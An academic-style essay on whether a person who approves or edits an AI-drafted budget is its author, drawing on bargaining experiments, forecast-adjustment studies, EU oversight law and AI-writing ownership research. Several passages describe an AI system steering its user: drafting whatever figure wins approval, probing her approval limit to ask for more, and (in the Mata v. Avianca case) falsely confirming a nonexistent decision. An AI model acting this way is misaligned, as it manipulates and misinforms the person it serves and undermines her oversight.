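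Volpe's argument also matters for authorship, because a system that looks for whatever wording people will approve has no position of its own to defend. If it worked for the charity's director alone, it might go from 90 to 50 as soon as she asked, without mentioning the staff contracts. She would get her figure without any exchange.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes sparing people even the criticism by having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf, because participants in existing systems must keep reading, writing and coming back. If a director's AI representative argues with the drafting system and returns with 60, the two systems have had plenty of exchange without her taking part.

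### Whether there is anyone on the other side

Exchange requires two parties, and many philosophers doubt that an AI system can be one of them. Yao holds that current systems do not form shared intentions, make commitments or share common knowledge, and create only a "functional illusion" of cooperation. Thomson-Jones (2026) argues in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* that generative AI's rules model some functions of agency but cannot make a system an agent. Matravers holds in *There's no such thing as AI art* that a human artist, unlike an AI, stakes something on each decision.

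If they are right, the director and the system cannot be co-authors on Bratman's account or on Bacharach and Tollefsen's. The system's replies may still matter. Someone who plays chess against a computer has to answer its moves even if the computer does not care about winning. Similarly, the director has to take the staff contracts into account because they bind the charity until the autumn, whether or not the system minds what happens to the staff.

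The system's lack of a stake does affect how the director should read its replies. When Wrench turned down £950, he risked losing a sale, so his refusal was some evidence of what the farm was worth to him. A finance manager who defends 65 through three meetings uses up time and goodwill, which suggests she thinks the point is important. A system loses nothing by keeping 65 or dropping it, so its persistence is no evidence that its case is strong, and the director has to judge only the reasons it gives.

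A software company may also be a second party, outside the conversation. If it instructed the system to favour high figures, it has a stake in the 90. But it wrote those instructions before the director said anything, and it will probably never read her reply. Much like General Electric's workers, she then faces somebody who took a position in advance and left no way to change it. Arguing with the system will not help her, though complaining to the company might.

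The objection is weakest when the AI system only mediates. Suppose three trustees disagree about the programme's share, and the system drafts a budget, collects their criticisms and redrafts until all three can accept it. The exchange is between the trustees, who have intentions and a stake in the charity. Whether or not the system is an agent, they can jointly author a budget that none of them typed, as two governments could at Camp David.

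When a director works alone, the view must be more modest. The exchange tests her figure but does not give her a co-author. The earlier account of power over the content could not settle whether to measure her power against the 50 she first wanted or the figure she wanted after reading the system's reasons. A defender of exchange can answer that her considered wish is the one she holds after raising her objections and hearing the replies.

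That answer depends on the replies being true. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case that Yao also discusses, asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had given him was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, but the decision did not exist. He had questioned the draft, and was worse off for believing the reply. If the charity's staff contracts really do run until the autumn, the director's 60 is what she would have chosen had she known about them from the start. If the system invented them, the ten points she conceded are the system's work, even though she typed the same 60 after the same number of rounds.

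## Do amendment rights change what is decided, and at what cost?

In the setter model, the charity's director can lose 30 points on the programme's share without the right to amend, but the model assumes that everyone calculates perfectly. Real people may leave a bad draft alone, make a good one worse, or argue over it until the money is due. Evidence on what people do comes from laboratory committees, parliaments, and companies that let staff correct a computer's forecasts.

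### Five people dividing $25

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn published what became the standard model of a group dividing money by majority vote. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. Every member cares only about her own share, and the total shrinks with each delay.

Suppose five members have $25 to divide, and a fifth of it disappears each time they fail to agree. Under a closed rule, they vote on the proposal at once. If it fails, each member can expect an average of $4, a fifth of the remaining $20. The proposer therefore buys two votes at $4 each, gives the other two members nothing and keeps $17.

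Under an open rule, a randomly chosen second member responds before any vote. That member can second the proposal, which brings it to a vote, or offer a rival division. The two members who would get nothing will always offer a rival, so the proposal has only an even chance of passing in the first round. The price of a vote also rises from $4 to $6, because a member who refuses an offer and is later left out may get a chance to amend. The proposer keeps $13. She could make amendment unlikely by paying all four of the others, but that would leave her with $1.

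Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested these predictions on students in Pittsburgh. Four groups of five played under the closed rule and four under the open rule. Each group divided $25 repeatedly, and the researchers called each round of play an election. Most groups held 15 elections, but the first group under each rule held ten. At the start of each election, everyone wrote down a proposed split, and a die roll determined which one went up on the blackboard.

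Closed-rule groups voted on the proposal immediately, and it needed three votes to pass. In open-rule groups, a second die chose one of the other four members to second the proposal or replace it. If that member wrote a replacement, the group voted between the two versions. The winning version went to the next round, where there was a fifth less money to divide. Members received new identity numbers before each election, which made it hard to reward or punish anyone for earlier behaviour. The researchers paid each student her earnings from four randomly chosen elections, plus $5.

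| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Next-highest share | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| Elections with no agreement in the first round | 0% | 3.6% | 50% | 25.5% |

The observed shares are averages over accepted offers. Proposers kept about a quarter less when others could amend, but still took more than anyone else.

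The two rules produced similar offers at first, but the offers diverged as the students learned. In the early elections, the two lowest offers in a proposal typically added up to about $10, close to an equal split. In the last five, that total averaged $3.29 under the closed rule and $7.06 under the open rule. By then, 65 per cent of closed-rule proposals gave two members no more than $2 between them, compared with 4 per cent of open-rule proposals. An amendment had to attract at least two other members to win the vote between the two versions, and amenders also improved with practice. The share of amendments that offered two others a better deal rose from 53 per cent in the first five elections to 84 per cent in the last five.

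Proposers took far less than the model predicts, and voters' refusals explain only part of the gap. Under both rules, members rejected every first-round offer below $4 and accepted nearly every offer of $5 or more. A closed-rule proposer could have kept $15 with little risk by paying two supporters $5 each, but hardly anyone proposed this, even in the last five elections. The students seem to have used $5, an equal fifth of the money, as a rule of thumb for a fair share. They cared much less about fairness to others, since a member who got $7 would usually vote for a division that gave two colleagues nothing.

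The same rule of thumb helps explain why the open rule caused fewer delays than predicted. Open-rule members should have held out for $6, but they always accepted $5, so a proposer could satisfy all four of them cheaply. Frechette and colleagues calculated that, given how much proposers were willing to ask for, offering every member at least $4 earned proposers $6.14 on average. Leaving out two members earned proposers only $5.03, because of the risk of an amendment.

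A second experiment tested whether closed-rule proposers would eventually learn to take more. The groups held 25 elections and included a graduate student who followed a computer's instructions. The researchers announced that one member was doing this, but not who or what the instructions were. The computer's basic method was to take the most one-sided proposal that had passed so far and add $2 to the proposer's share. In the last three elections, proposals gave the proposer an average of $12.05, compared with $9.22 in the first experiment. Some of that increase may have come from the ten extra elections.

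The computer also found the limit. A division of $15, $5 and $5 passed all three times it came up, but three proposals that offered would-be supporters only $4 or $4.50 got no votes from them. An AI system whose developers reward both high figures and approvals could find a director's limit in the same way, since each approval would be evidence that it could ask for slightly more.

### What the right to amend cost the group

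Each failure to agree in the first round cost the group $5. Open-rule groups failed in 14 of 55 elections, so they lost at least $1.27 per election on average, while closed-rule groups lost about 18 cents. Every member had the same chance of proposing, so an average member could earn at most about $4.75 per election under the open rule and $4.96 under the closed rule. The open rule slightly reduced a member's average earnings but made her much less likely to receive nothing.

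Amendment rights could be more wasteful elsewhere. Britz and Gersbach (2018), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, reworked the theory and found that delays can last much longer than Baron and Ferejohn predicted, with less equal shares at the end. The waste can be so large that every member would prefer a closed rule if they had to choose before knowing who would propose. Britz and Gersbach point out that members voting on a seconded proposal know that rejecting it will lead to another round, but members choosing between a proposal and an amendment face another round either way, so the prospect of delay gives them no reason to keep the original. The students in Pittsburgh avoided this problem, but they were dividing only $25.

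Much of this does not apply to one director and one AI system. Closed-rule proposers gained mostly by leaving two people out, and the system cannot leave out the only person whose approval it needs. With a single approver, the closed rule resembles the ultimatum game, in which proposers usually offer nearly half. The director's edit also takes effect without a vote and need not cost her a fifth of the budget. The students were all competing for the same dollars, whereas the director and the system might agree about most of the budget.

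The experiment applies better to a board of five trustees. If they can only vote yes or no on an AI draft and three votes pass it, the system can please three trustees and cut whatever the other two care about. If any trustee might amend the draft, ignoring the other two becomes risky. The right to amend therefore benefits people outside the majority most, because the proposer does not need their votes.

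Other experiments come closer to the director's position. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of this research, reports that groups of three took longer to agree when one member had a veto. When researchers separated the power to veto from the power to propose, the veto was worth more. That is encouraging for a director who has only a veto, but in these groups the proposer was chosen by lot, whereas the system writes every draft.

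The survey also covers groups whose members could send each other messages before anyone proposed. In five-member groups that decided by majority, the messages helped the proposer, because the other members competed for a place in the winning coalition by naming the smallest share they would accept, and the proposer picked those who asked for the least. In groups that needed everyone's agreement, the messages were mostly public and about fairness, and the results became more equal. A director who tells the system that she would accept 70 gives away the same information as the competing members did. She is then likely to get a draft at 70, which matters much less if she can easily edit it than if she can only say yes or no.

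### Legislatures that cannot amend

The US House of Representatives has gradually limited its members' right to amend bills. Frechette and colleagues cite figures showing that restrictive rules applied to 15 per cent of bills in 1977–78 and 66 per cent in 1991–92. According to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members Power to Change Bills*, the trend has grown under speakers of both parties, even as members file more amendments. Julie Johnson, a first-term Democrat from Texas, had submitted several, and the Rules Committee had blocked all but one. Party leaders want to keep control and save time, because open votes on amendments could force them into long negotiations when only a few seats separate the parties.

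It is harder to tell how much this has changed the laws that pass. Leaders choose the rule for each bill and are most likely to forbid amendments when they fear that one would succeed, so a simple comparison of open-rule and closed-rule bills would mislead. In *Do Restrictive Rules Produce Nonmedian Outcomes?* (2008), Monroe and Robinson inferred from how members split on final votes that restrictive rules moved policy away from the middle of the House and towards the majority party. The setter model predicts a shift in this direction, but researchers can only estimate where a bill lies relative to the middle, whereas they can measure laboratory outcomes exactly, in dollars.

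Members can sometimes trade away their right to amend. The House has to approve each restrictive rule by a vote, so the majority party needs its moderates to support it. *The Cost of Majority‐Party Bias* examines every amendment that the Rules Committee considered when it wrote structured rules between 2005 and 2010. The results are mixed, but they suggest that moderates in the majority party often got amendments of their own in return for supporting rules that limited other members' amendments.

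The European Parliament can amend most ordinary EU legislation, but it must then agree on a text with the Council, which represents the national governments. For many international agreements, it can only give or refuse its consent. In February 2010 it refused an agreement that gave American investigators access to records of European bank transfers. Five months later it approved a new version, which required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request. The members could not write that safeguard into the text themselves, but the governments on both sides wanted an agreement badly enough to negotiate another one.

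A yes-or-no vote can also affect a text before the vote takes place. König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, studied the negotiations over the EU's 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam. National governments negotiated the treaty, and their parliaments could only ratify or reject it. The governments that tended to do best had parliaments that were sceptical of integration and disagreed with them moderately. A negotiator in that position can truthfully say that she would like to concede more but her parliament would not ratify it. Governments that disagreed sharply with their parliaments did poorly. König and Slapin had to use opinion polls of each party's voters to infer what the parties in parliament wanted, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

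These cases help the charity's director only if refusing a draft leads the drafter to make a better offer. The American government made a better offer after it was refused because it wanted the bank data. A system that drafts 80 because it predicts she will accept 80 has no reason to improve its offer, and a system that ignores refusals will not improve it either.

### Why a majority might give up the right to amend

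When a House majority votes for a closed rule, it gives up its own right to amend the bill. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) argued that it does so because a committee has little reason to study a subject, or to report honestly what it found, if the full chamber will rewrite its bill anyway.

In their model, nobody knows at first what a policy will lead to. A committee can spend resources to find out, but its aims differ somewhat from those of the chamber. In the charity example, suppose the right share for the programme depends on how many people will need it next year. The share that would suit the director could be anything from 0 to 100, with every figure equally likely. The system can work out the need, but its target is always, say, 10 points higher than the share she would want if she knew the need too.

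If the director can amend freely, she will mark the draft down, because she knows about the 10 points. A system that expects this has a reason to exaggerate, which gives her a reason to mark the draft down further. As a result, she can learn from the draft only roughly whether the need is high or low. On average the budget comes out where she wants it, so the system gets no advantage from having done the analysis.

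If the director can only accept or refuse a draft, and the fallback would be badly wrong, she will accept one that sets the budget at the system's target. Exaggerating the need would not bring the budget closer to that target, so the draft reveals the true need. Her budget ends up 10 points too high, which can be much better than one based on a rough guess.

The table applies Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas to the charity, assuming a fallback that is right on average. Each figure is the typical distance, in points, between the final budget and what the director would want if she knew the need. (It is the square root of the average squared error, so large mistakes count heavily.)

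| How much higher the system wants the share | No analysis | Analysis, free amendment | Analysis, yes or no only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 29 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 points | 29 | 18 | 12 |
| 15 points | 29 | 21 | 20 |
| 20 points | 29 | 25 | 29 |

A director whose system leans only 5 points too high does better with a yes-or-no vote than with the right to amend. The advantage disappears at about 16 points. At slightly more than 20, the vote leaves her worse off than if nobody had done any analysis. The system whose target is 90 when hers is 50 leans 40 points too high, so she should keep her right to amend.

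Gilligan and Krehbiel argued that the closed rule has a second advantage because it rewards the drafter for learning the facts. With a difference of 10 points, their formulas imply that a drafter would be willing to put in about two-thirds more effort to learn them under a closed rule than under an open one. This matters for a finance manager deciding whether to spend her weekend on a forecast that the trustees may ignore. It matters much less for an AI system, because its developers and computing budget largely determine how much analysis it does, whatever the director later does to the draft. The argument about exaggeration could still apply if developers trained a system on the budgets that remained after people had edited its drafts, since the system might learn to propose high figures at the start.

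*Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) finds that the more biased a bill's sponsor is, the less likely the House is to consider the bill under a closed rule, which bars amendments. This fits the theory that a chamber gives up its right to amend only when it trusts the drafter.

The laboratory evidence is less favourable. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) ran what they describe as the first experimental test. Two informed participants with opposite biases advised a third, who decided. Under the open rule, the decider could choose any policy after hearing both advisers. Under the closed rule, she had to choose between the first adviser's proposal and a fixed fallback, and the second adviser could only comment.

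Deciders learned something useful from biased advisers under both rules, and learned less when the biases were larger, as Gilligan and Krehbiel had predicted. But there was no evidence that the closed rule led to better-informed decisions, and deciders did better overall under the open rule. Adding a second adviser under the open rule did not help. Deciders with one adviser tended to follow the recommendation and so avoided their worst mistakes, while those who heard two conflicting recommendations often froze and ignored both. A director who asks two AI systems for a budget and gets 30 from one and 80 from the other may do the same.

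The strongest part of the case for closed rules is that they encourage advisers to acquire information. Battaglini and colleagues did not test this, because they gave the advisers their information. They also did not test a closed rule with a single adviser, the version closest to a director with one AI system. Their result is a good reason to doubt that closed rules make drafters more candid, but it provides little evidence about whether they make drafters work harder.

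Since 1974 the US Congress has often agreed in advance to vote on trade agreements without amendment, for a different reason. Another government has already accepted the text, usually by giving way on some points in return for others. If Congress changed one of those points, that would in effect be a counteroffer, and the other government could reopen everything else. A government that expects this will hold back its best offer for the second negotiation.

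Congress can still influence the text of a trade agreement without amending it on the floor. The United States, Mexico and Canada signed a new agreement in November 2018, but Democratic leaders in the House would not bring it to a vote as it stood. In December 2019 the three governments signed changes that strengthened the enforcement of labour rules and removed a guaranteed period of protection for some expensive drugs. The House approved the revised agreement later that month.

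Some AI drafts have the same structure. If an AI agent has negotiated a lease for the charity's second site, the director cannot lower the rent by editing the draft. She can refuse the lease, or send the agent back to ask for a lower rent and risk losing the break clause that the landlord agreed to in return for the original rent.

### People who correct a forecast

A closed rule may also protect a good draft from bad corrections. It is easier to judge whether an amendment improved a sales forecast than a budget, because a forecast can be checked against actual sales, while people want different things from a budget. Many companies have a computer forecast demand for each product and let staff change the figure, which gives researchers many amendments to study.

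Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies for *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009). In three of the companies, the staff's changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, because staff who raised forecasts were generally too optimistic.

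The difference in size probably arises because people need a reason to make a large change. A planner who doubles the forecast for ice cream may know about a promotion that is missing from the computer's data, while one who raises it by 2 per cent may only be reacting to last week's sales, which the forecast already takes into account. Her small change takes time and adds an error of her own.

*Evaluating Human Behaviour in Response to AI Recommendations for Judgemental Forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) found a similar bias towards optimism among retail planners who could override an AI system's forecasts. The planners made large upward changes more often than large downward ones, but the upward changes were often inaccurate and the downward ones generally helped.

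Even a skilled person may gain little by amending a forecast. Suppose the system's forecast of the number of clients in a programme is typically off by 5, and the director's own guess is typically off by 10, for unrelated reasons. If she replaces the forecast with her guess, she doubles the typical error. The best she can do is move the forecast a fifth of the way towards her guess, which reduces the error from 5 to about 4.5. That is a small improvement for an afternoon's work, and she would have to know how reliable both figures were to choose the right adjustment. But if the landlord has told her that the second site will close in June and the forecast doesn't account for it, she can correct a much larger mistake in a minute.

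This doesn't mean that she should accept the 90. The system may have reached it by predicting 400 clients and then deciding that the programme matters more than the charity's reserves. She probably has no better estimate, so she should usually leave the 400 alone unless she has specific news. But how much the programme matters compared with the reserves is for her and her trustees to decide, even if the system predicts more accurately than they do. If she weighs them differently, even a small change can bring the budget closer to what she wants. However, if the draft shows only the 90, she cannot tell whether she is overruling the system's priorities or its prediction.

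## Does a right to amend count if it is never used?

Unlike planners who correct a forecast, a director who could have changed the budget but approved it unchanged leaves no record of amendments. The views of authorship differ sharply on how much authorship she has.

If authorship means power over the content, a person who never uses her right to amend may still have a lot of it, because a system that predicts she would correct a high figure may draft 60 instead of 80. But the unused right gives her no authorship if authorship means contribution.

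An unused right to amend can also matter without affecting the draft, because it changes what her approval reveals about her wishes. A diner who orders the set menu in a restaurant that refuses substitutions shows only that she prefers the menu to going elsewhere. If the kitchen would have swapped any dish, the same order is good evidence that she likes every dish.

Suppose the director approves 75 when refusing would mean last year's 20. Her approval shows that her ideal is between 47.5, the midpoint of the two figures, and 100. If she could also have edited the figure, but the effort was worthwhile only for a change of more than ten points, her approval shows that her ideal is between 65 and 85. If editing took no effort, it shows that she wants 75. All of this assumes that she read the draft and knew she could change it.

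### Plans that people could edit

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* reports an experiment with Plan Mode, which Microsoft researchers built for an AI agent in Excel. In this mode, the agent asks questions about the task and then writes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, which the user can rewrite, reorder or delete before the agent changes the workbook. Twenty-four people each did one task in Plan Mode and a similar one in Act Mode, where the agent starts work at once. Some made a personal budget and a schedule, while others used large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film.

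Only two of the 24 participants edited the plan directly, and ten changed the first plan by any means, including asking the agent to do it. Yet 14 spoke favourably about being able to edit or rearrange the steps. The finished spreadsheets had much the same features in both modes. When asked who was creatively responsible for each spreadsheet, 16 people named themselves after using Plan Mode and 14 after using Act Mode, so being able to edit the plan made little difference to whether they saw the result as their own work.

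*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* cannot isolate the effect of the right to edit, because Act Mode had no plan. People who preferred Plan Mode may have liked seeing the plan, or may have liked an agent that asked before acting. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and those answers contained 82 per cent of the further detail they gave about their earlier requests. Most of their influence on the plan therefore came before the agent wrote it, and someone who has just answered four questions has less reason to edit the plan.

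The setting may also have discouraged editing. Participants controlled a researcher's screen remotely and had about 15 minutes for each task. The researchers suspect that some people didn't edit the plan because they trusted the agent too readily. A better test would give everyone the same questions and the same plan, and let only half the participants edit the plan.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes another Microsoft prototype, a web agent that also proposes a plan for its user to edit. Twelve people supervised it on three jobs at once, such as ordering a pizza. Seven changed a plan before the agent began, usually to add a personal preference. They could do this by typing a message or editing the steps, so the fair comparison is with the ten of 24 spreadsheet users who changed the plan by any means. The share was higher for the web agent, but the difference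 is small for groups of this size.

Three of the twelve were disappointed because the agent did not adopt their changes. They used their right to amend and it had no effect, so whether people use such a right does not prove whether it gives them any power.

Once the agent is running, it gives its user less choice. Before an irreversible action, such as uploading a file, it asks her to approve or disapprove. Four participants asked for a third option because they wanted to change the plan while the agent was working. Others wanted fewer decisions. Six thought the agent didn't need to ask before putting an item in a shopping cart, and three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves.

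### Two points of control

Older experiments, which used simple statistical models, came much closer to isolating the right to amend. Psychologists had found that people who see a forecasting formula make mistakes often return to their own judgement, even when their judgement is worse than the formula. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect formula if they could change its forecasts.

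In their first experiment, 288 people predicted 20 American high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's, and accurate forecasts earned a bonus. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 points on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points.

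A second experiment, with 816 people online, reduced the size of the permitted change.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

Moving each forecast by up to two points can reduce an average error of 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and only if every change is in the correct direction. The right to do so still attracted about as many people as a right to move forecasts by up to ten points. People also used only half to two-thirds of their allowance, even when it was just two points.

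Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the outcome but do not much mind how little. This makes acceptance a poor measure of authorship. Suppose the director wants 50, and the system drafts 90 and lets her move the figure by two points. She can only get it down to 88, but she may be more willing to approve that than a figure she could not change at all. A developer who wanted more approvals could offer her that right and give up almost no control over the result.

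The participants acted sensibly, however. They wanted accurate forecasts, the model forecast better than most of them did, and those who could adjust it made smaller errors because more of them used it. The director, by contrast, wants a particular budget, so a token right to amend that persuades her to accept the draft may do her no good.

Later researchers have found the same effect on other tasks. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals, which averaged 190. About 51 per cent of those who could not change the model's predictions chose to use the model, compared with 74 per cent of those who could change them by up to 50 bicycles. Showing people how the model worked raised the share only from 60 to 64 per cent, which could easily be chance. In an experiment in *Creative Drive and Algorithm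 Aversion*, a right to change the algorithm's output did more to make people accept it than a say in its input.

The effect is smaller when people cannot choose their own forecasts instead of the model's. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the test-score task but had 292 people choose between a model's forecasts and another person's, which they were told were equally accurate. People chose the model two-thirds of the time when they could not adjust the forecasts. A right to adjust them raised that share by 7 percentage points. Some of the much larger effect in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from people's confidence in their own forecasts.

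### The authority to change a decision

European law has to deal with unused rights to amend because an organisation could otherwise avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It would hardly apply to the charity's budget, but it might if an AI system assessed people's applications for hardship grants and a member of staff approved its list.

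The main guidance on what counts as human involvement is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, a European advisory body, which revised them in February 2018. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the 2017 draft says oversight has to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer needs both the authority and the competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data. Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* warned that few people would be qualified to assess fully how an algorithm works.

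A reviewer can pass this test without changing anything. If she examines two hundred recommendations properly and agrees with them all, the charity can still say that a person made the decisions. A junior employee fails the test if she must ask a manager before departing from the list, or if she doesn't understand the grant rules.

A long record of agreement can still count against an organisation. The *SCHUFA* case (2023), before the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a German agency that supplied credit scores to banks. The banks made the lending decisions, but according to the German court that referred the case, they refused a loan almost every time the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank drew strongly on it, even though the bank was free to ignore it.

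Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk AI systems once the Act's rules for them take effect. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation and to disregard, override or reverse its output. For a grant application, these powers are as good as a right to amend, because the grant is either paid or refused, and reversing a refusal means paying it. For a budget they may be worth much less, because a director who can disregard the AI's figure of 90 but cannot enter another is left with last year's 20.

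These laws protect the applicant and do not decide authorship, but their test also helps determine whether an unused right to amend is real. A director cannot use her authority to change the 90 if she has no idea how the spreadsheet works, and she has no occasion to use it if she never looks at the figure.

### Why nobody changed the draft

A list of approvals doesn't show whether a draft went through unchanged because it was good, because changing it was too much trouble, or because nobody read it.

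Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed people who disliked a draft but found it hard to change. They asked 31 newcomers to use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides for a talk. When the first result was poor, several people thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for changes. One said that removing a block of text seemed to take longer than creating the seven other slides. Some wanted to edit the slides themselves because they could not explain to the agent what they wanted beyond "better images" or "less text-heavy" slides. If such people give up and approve the draft, they are approving something they have read and still want to be different.

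Other approvals come from people who have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Agents also produce plans, actions and results faster than anyone can review them. The three researchers argue that heavy use of automation erodes the skills a reviewer needs. If so, a right to amend can lose its value through disuse. A director who has not built a budget for five years may no longer be competent to change one, even if they still have the authority.

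Some people fall between these groups. One participant in the study by Mozannar and colleagues noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, but trusted it anyway. Another was lenient with the plans because they didn't know the system well enough to judge it. Both had looked at the agent's work, but neither approval is good evidence that it was what they wanted.

Counting edits does not solve the problem. The people who could adjust forecasts in Sele and Chugunova's experiment changed 63 per cent of them. But they changed only 60 per cent of the forecasts with the largest errors, compared with 64 per cent of the rest, and they moved the worst forecasts by less. They had the same nine facts as the model and never learned the right answers, so even if they were careful, they had little chance of telling which forecasts were badly wrong. Leaving a draft unchanged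 is evidence that it is good only if the reader could have recognised a bad one.

Better evidence comes from changing something and seeing how the director responds. The table shows the response to expect for each of the three possible reasons she has been approving drafts.

| Test | The draft was good | Editing cost too much | She did not read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what share the draft gives the programme and what she would prefer | Knows the figure and wants no other | Knows the figure and wants another | Does not know the figure |
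| Make editing much easier | Few more changes | Many more changes | Few more changes |
| Put a serious mistake into a practice draft | Corrects it | Corrects or refuses it if it is bad enough | Approves it |

The mistake has to be one that she would recognise. If her landlord has told her that the second site will close in June, a draft that budgets for its rent until December is a fair test of whether she reads. A forecast of 400 clients that should have been 350 is not a fair test, because a careful reader could miss it. The time she takes to approve a draft also gives some evidence. Someone who approves a forty-page budget in four seconds has not read it, although someone who leaves it open for an hour may not have read it either.

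The charity could also ask the director for a figure before she opens the draft. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Some saw the system's answer before making their own judgement and others saw it afterwards, and incorrect answers affected people's judgements. If the director writes down 50 and then approves a draft with 50, she agreed with the system rather than merely deferring to it. If she writes down 50 and approves 75, the draft may have persuaded her or she may have given up, and the charity would need the other tests to tell which.

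If the director has read the draft and could easily have changed it, her right to amend it should count even if she didn't use it. Keeping the figure is then a much fuller decision than preferring 75 to 20, and she is accountable for it even though she didn't contribute it. Her approval is weaker evidence of what she wanted if the draft was hard to edit, and no evidence if she never read it.

Her right may have changed the draft even then. The charity could test this by telling the system that she can no longer edit its budgets and seeing whether its figure rises from 60 to 80. With many current tools the figure would probably stay the same, because a language model cannot respond to its user's rights if it has no information about them. If the figure did rise, her right had been keeping it 20 points lower, even in years when she approved the budget unread. Drivers likewise slow down for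 a speed camera with no film in it. Like the director who was on holiday, she would have influenced the figure without choosing it.

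## Does the draft steer the person who edits it?

A director who reads an AI-drafted budget closely and changes what she dislikes has made full use of her right to amend it. The result may still be much closer to the AI's draft than to the budget she would have written from scratch. If so, judging her authorship by her edits would overstate it, because she kept many of the draft's choices without thinking to question them.

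Most studies measure how much people feel a text is theirs, which takes only a question or two. Fewer compare an edited text with what the same person writes alone. Those that do suggest that people are poor judges of how much of a draft they have kept.

### Thirty words of a postcard

The most direct comparison of editing an AI draft with accepting it unchanged is a July 2022 study reported in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023). Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to publish four postcards from an imagined trip to New York. Each person wrote one postcard alone, took one exactly as the language model GPT-3 had written it, chose one from three AI postcards, and could change up to 30 words of an AI draft for another. Afterwards, they marked who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI".

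People felt more in control of the AI postcard they could edit than of those they chose or simply received, but their sense of ownership did not differ significantly among the three. All three felt much less like their own than the postcard they had written themselves.

This is weak evidence against the idea that being allowed to amend a text makes it feel like one's own. The researchers had asked GPT-3 for 100 to 200 words, so an allowance of 30 covered less than a third of the text. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference, and the average rating leaned slightly towards the person when she could edit. People who felt more in control of a postcard also tended to feel more ownership of it, however they had produced it. In forecasting, by contrast, people became much more willing to use a formula once they could move its forecasts by two points, so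 a small right to amend may do more for acceptance than for ownership.

Most participants signed the AI postcards, although most thought the text belonged to the AI. For each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI when they filled in the author's name. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI Ghostwriter Effect. In a second experiment, 96 people received postcards that they could not change and picked the author from a list that included the AI, and 71 of them named it. The list probably accounts for much of the increase, so a form's design can change who gets the credit even when everyone's contribution stays the same.

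In the second experiment, researchers also told participants that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written some of the postcards, although GPT-3 had written them all. People felt slightly more ownership when they believed that an AI had written the text than when they believed Sasha had. Seventy-nine of them gave Sasha credit, and one participant explained that a person is not a tool.

Two later studies come close to comparing editing with acceptance. According to the trade publication HR Dive, researchers at Penn State and the University of Southern California gave about 270 professionals a series of writing tests. People who copied and pasted an AI answer felt 20 per cent less ownership than people who worked without AI, although they enjoyed the task more. A third group wrote a draft by hand, then used AI to improve it. They felt as much ownership as people who used no AI, according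 to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training page that summarises the experiment. But this group was amending its own text, whereas the charity's director is amending text the system wrote.

Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence* describes a study of 1,923 workers in the United States and Canada. Those who accepted AI answers with little change felt less ownership of their ideas than those who edited, questioned or rejected them. But the workers chose how much to edit. Someone who arrives with firm ideas will probably edit more and feel more ownership, even if the editing itself has no effect.

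### Who writes first

Other experiments vary the stage at which people get AI help. In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write short essays, either without AI or with its help in planning, drafting or revising. Every kind of help lowered ownership. Planning help lowered it only slightly, and a full AI draft lowered it most, even though the system worked from the participant's own outline. Participants who received a full draft credited the system with 57 per cent of the text and 27 per cent of the ideas, according to a summary of the paper. Their essays were also the best, averaging 7.3 out of 9, compared with 5.7 for people who had no help.

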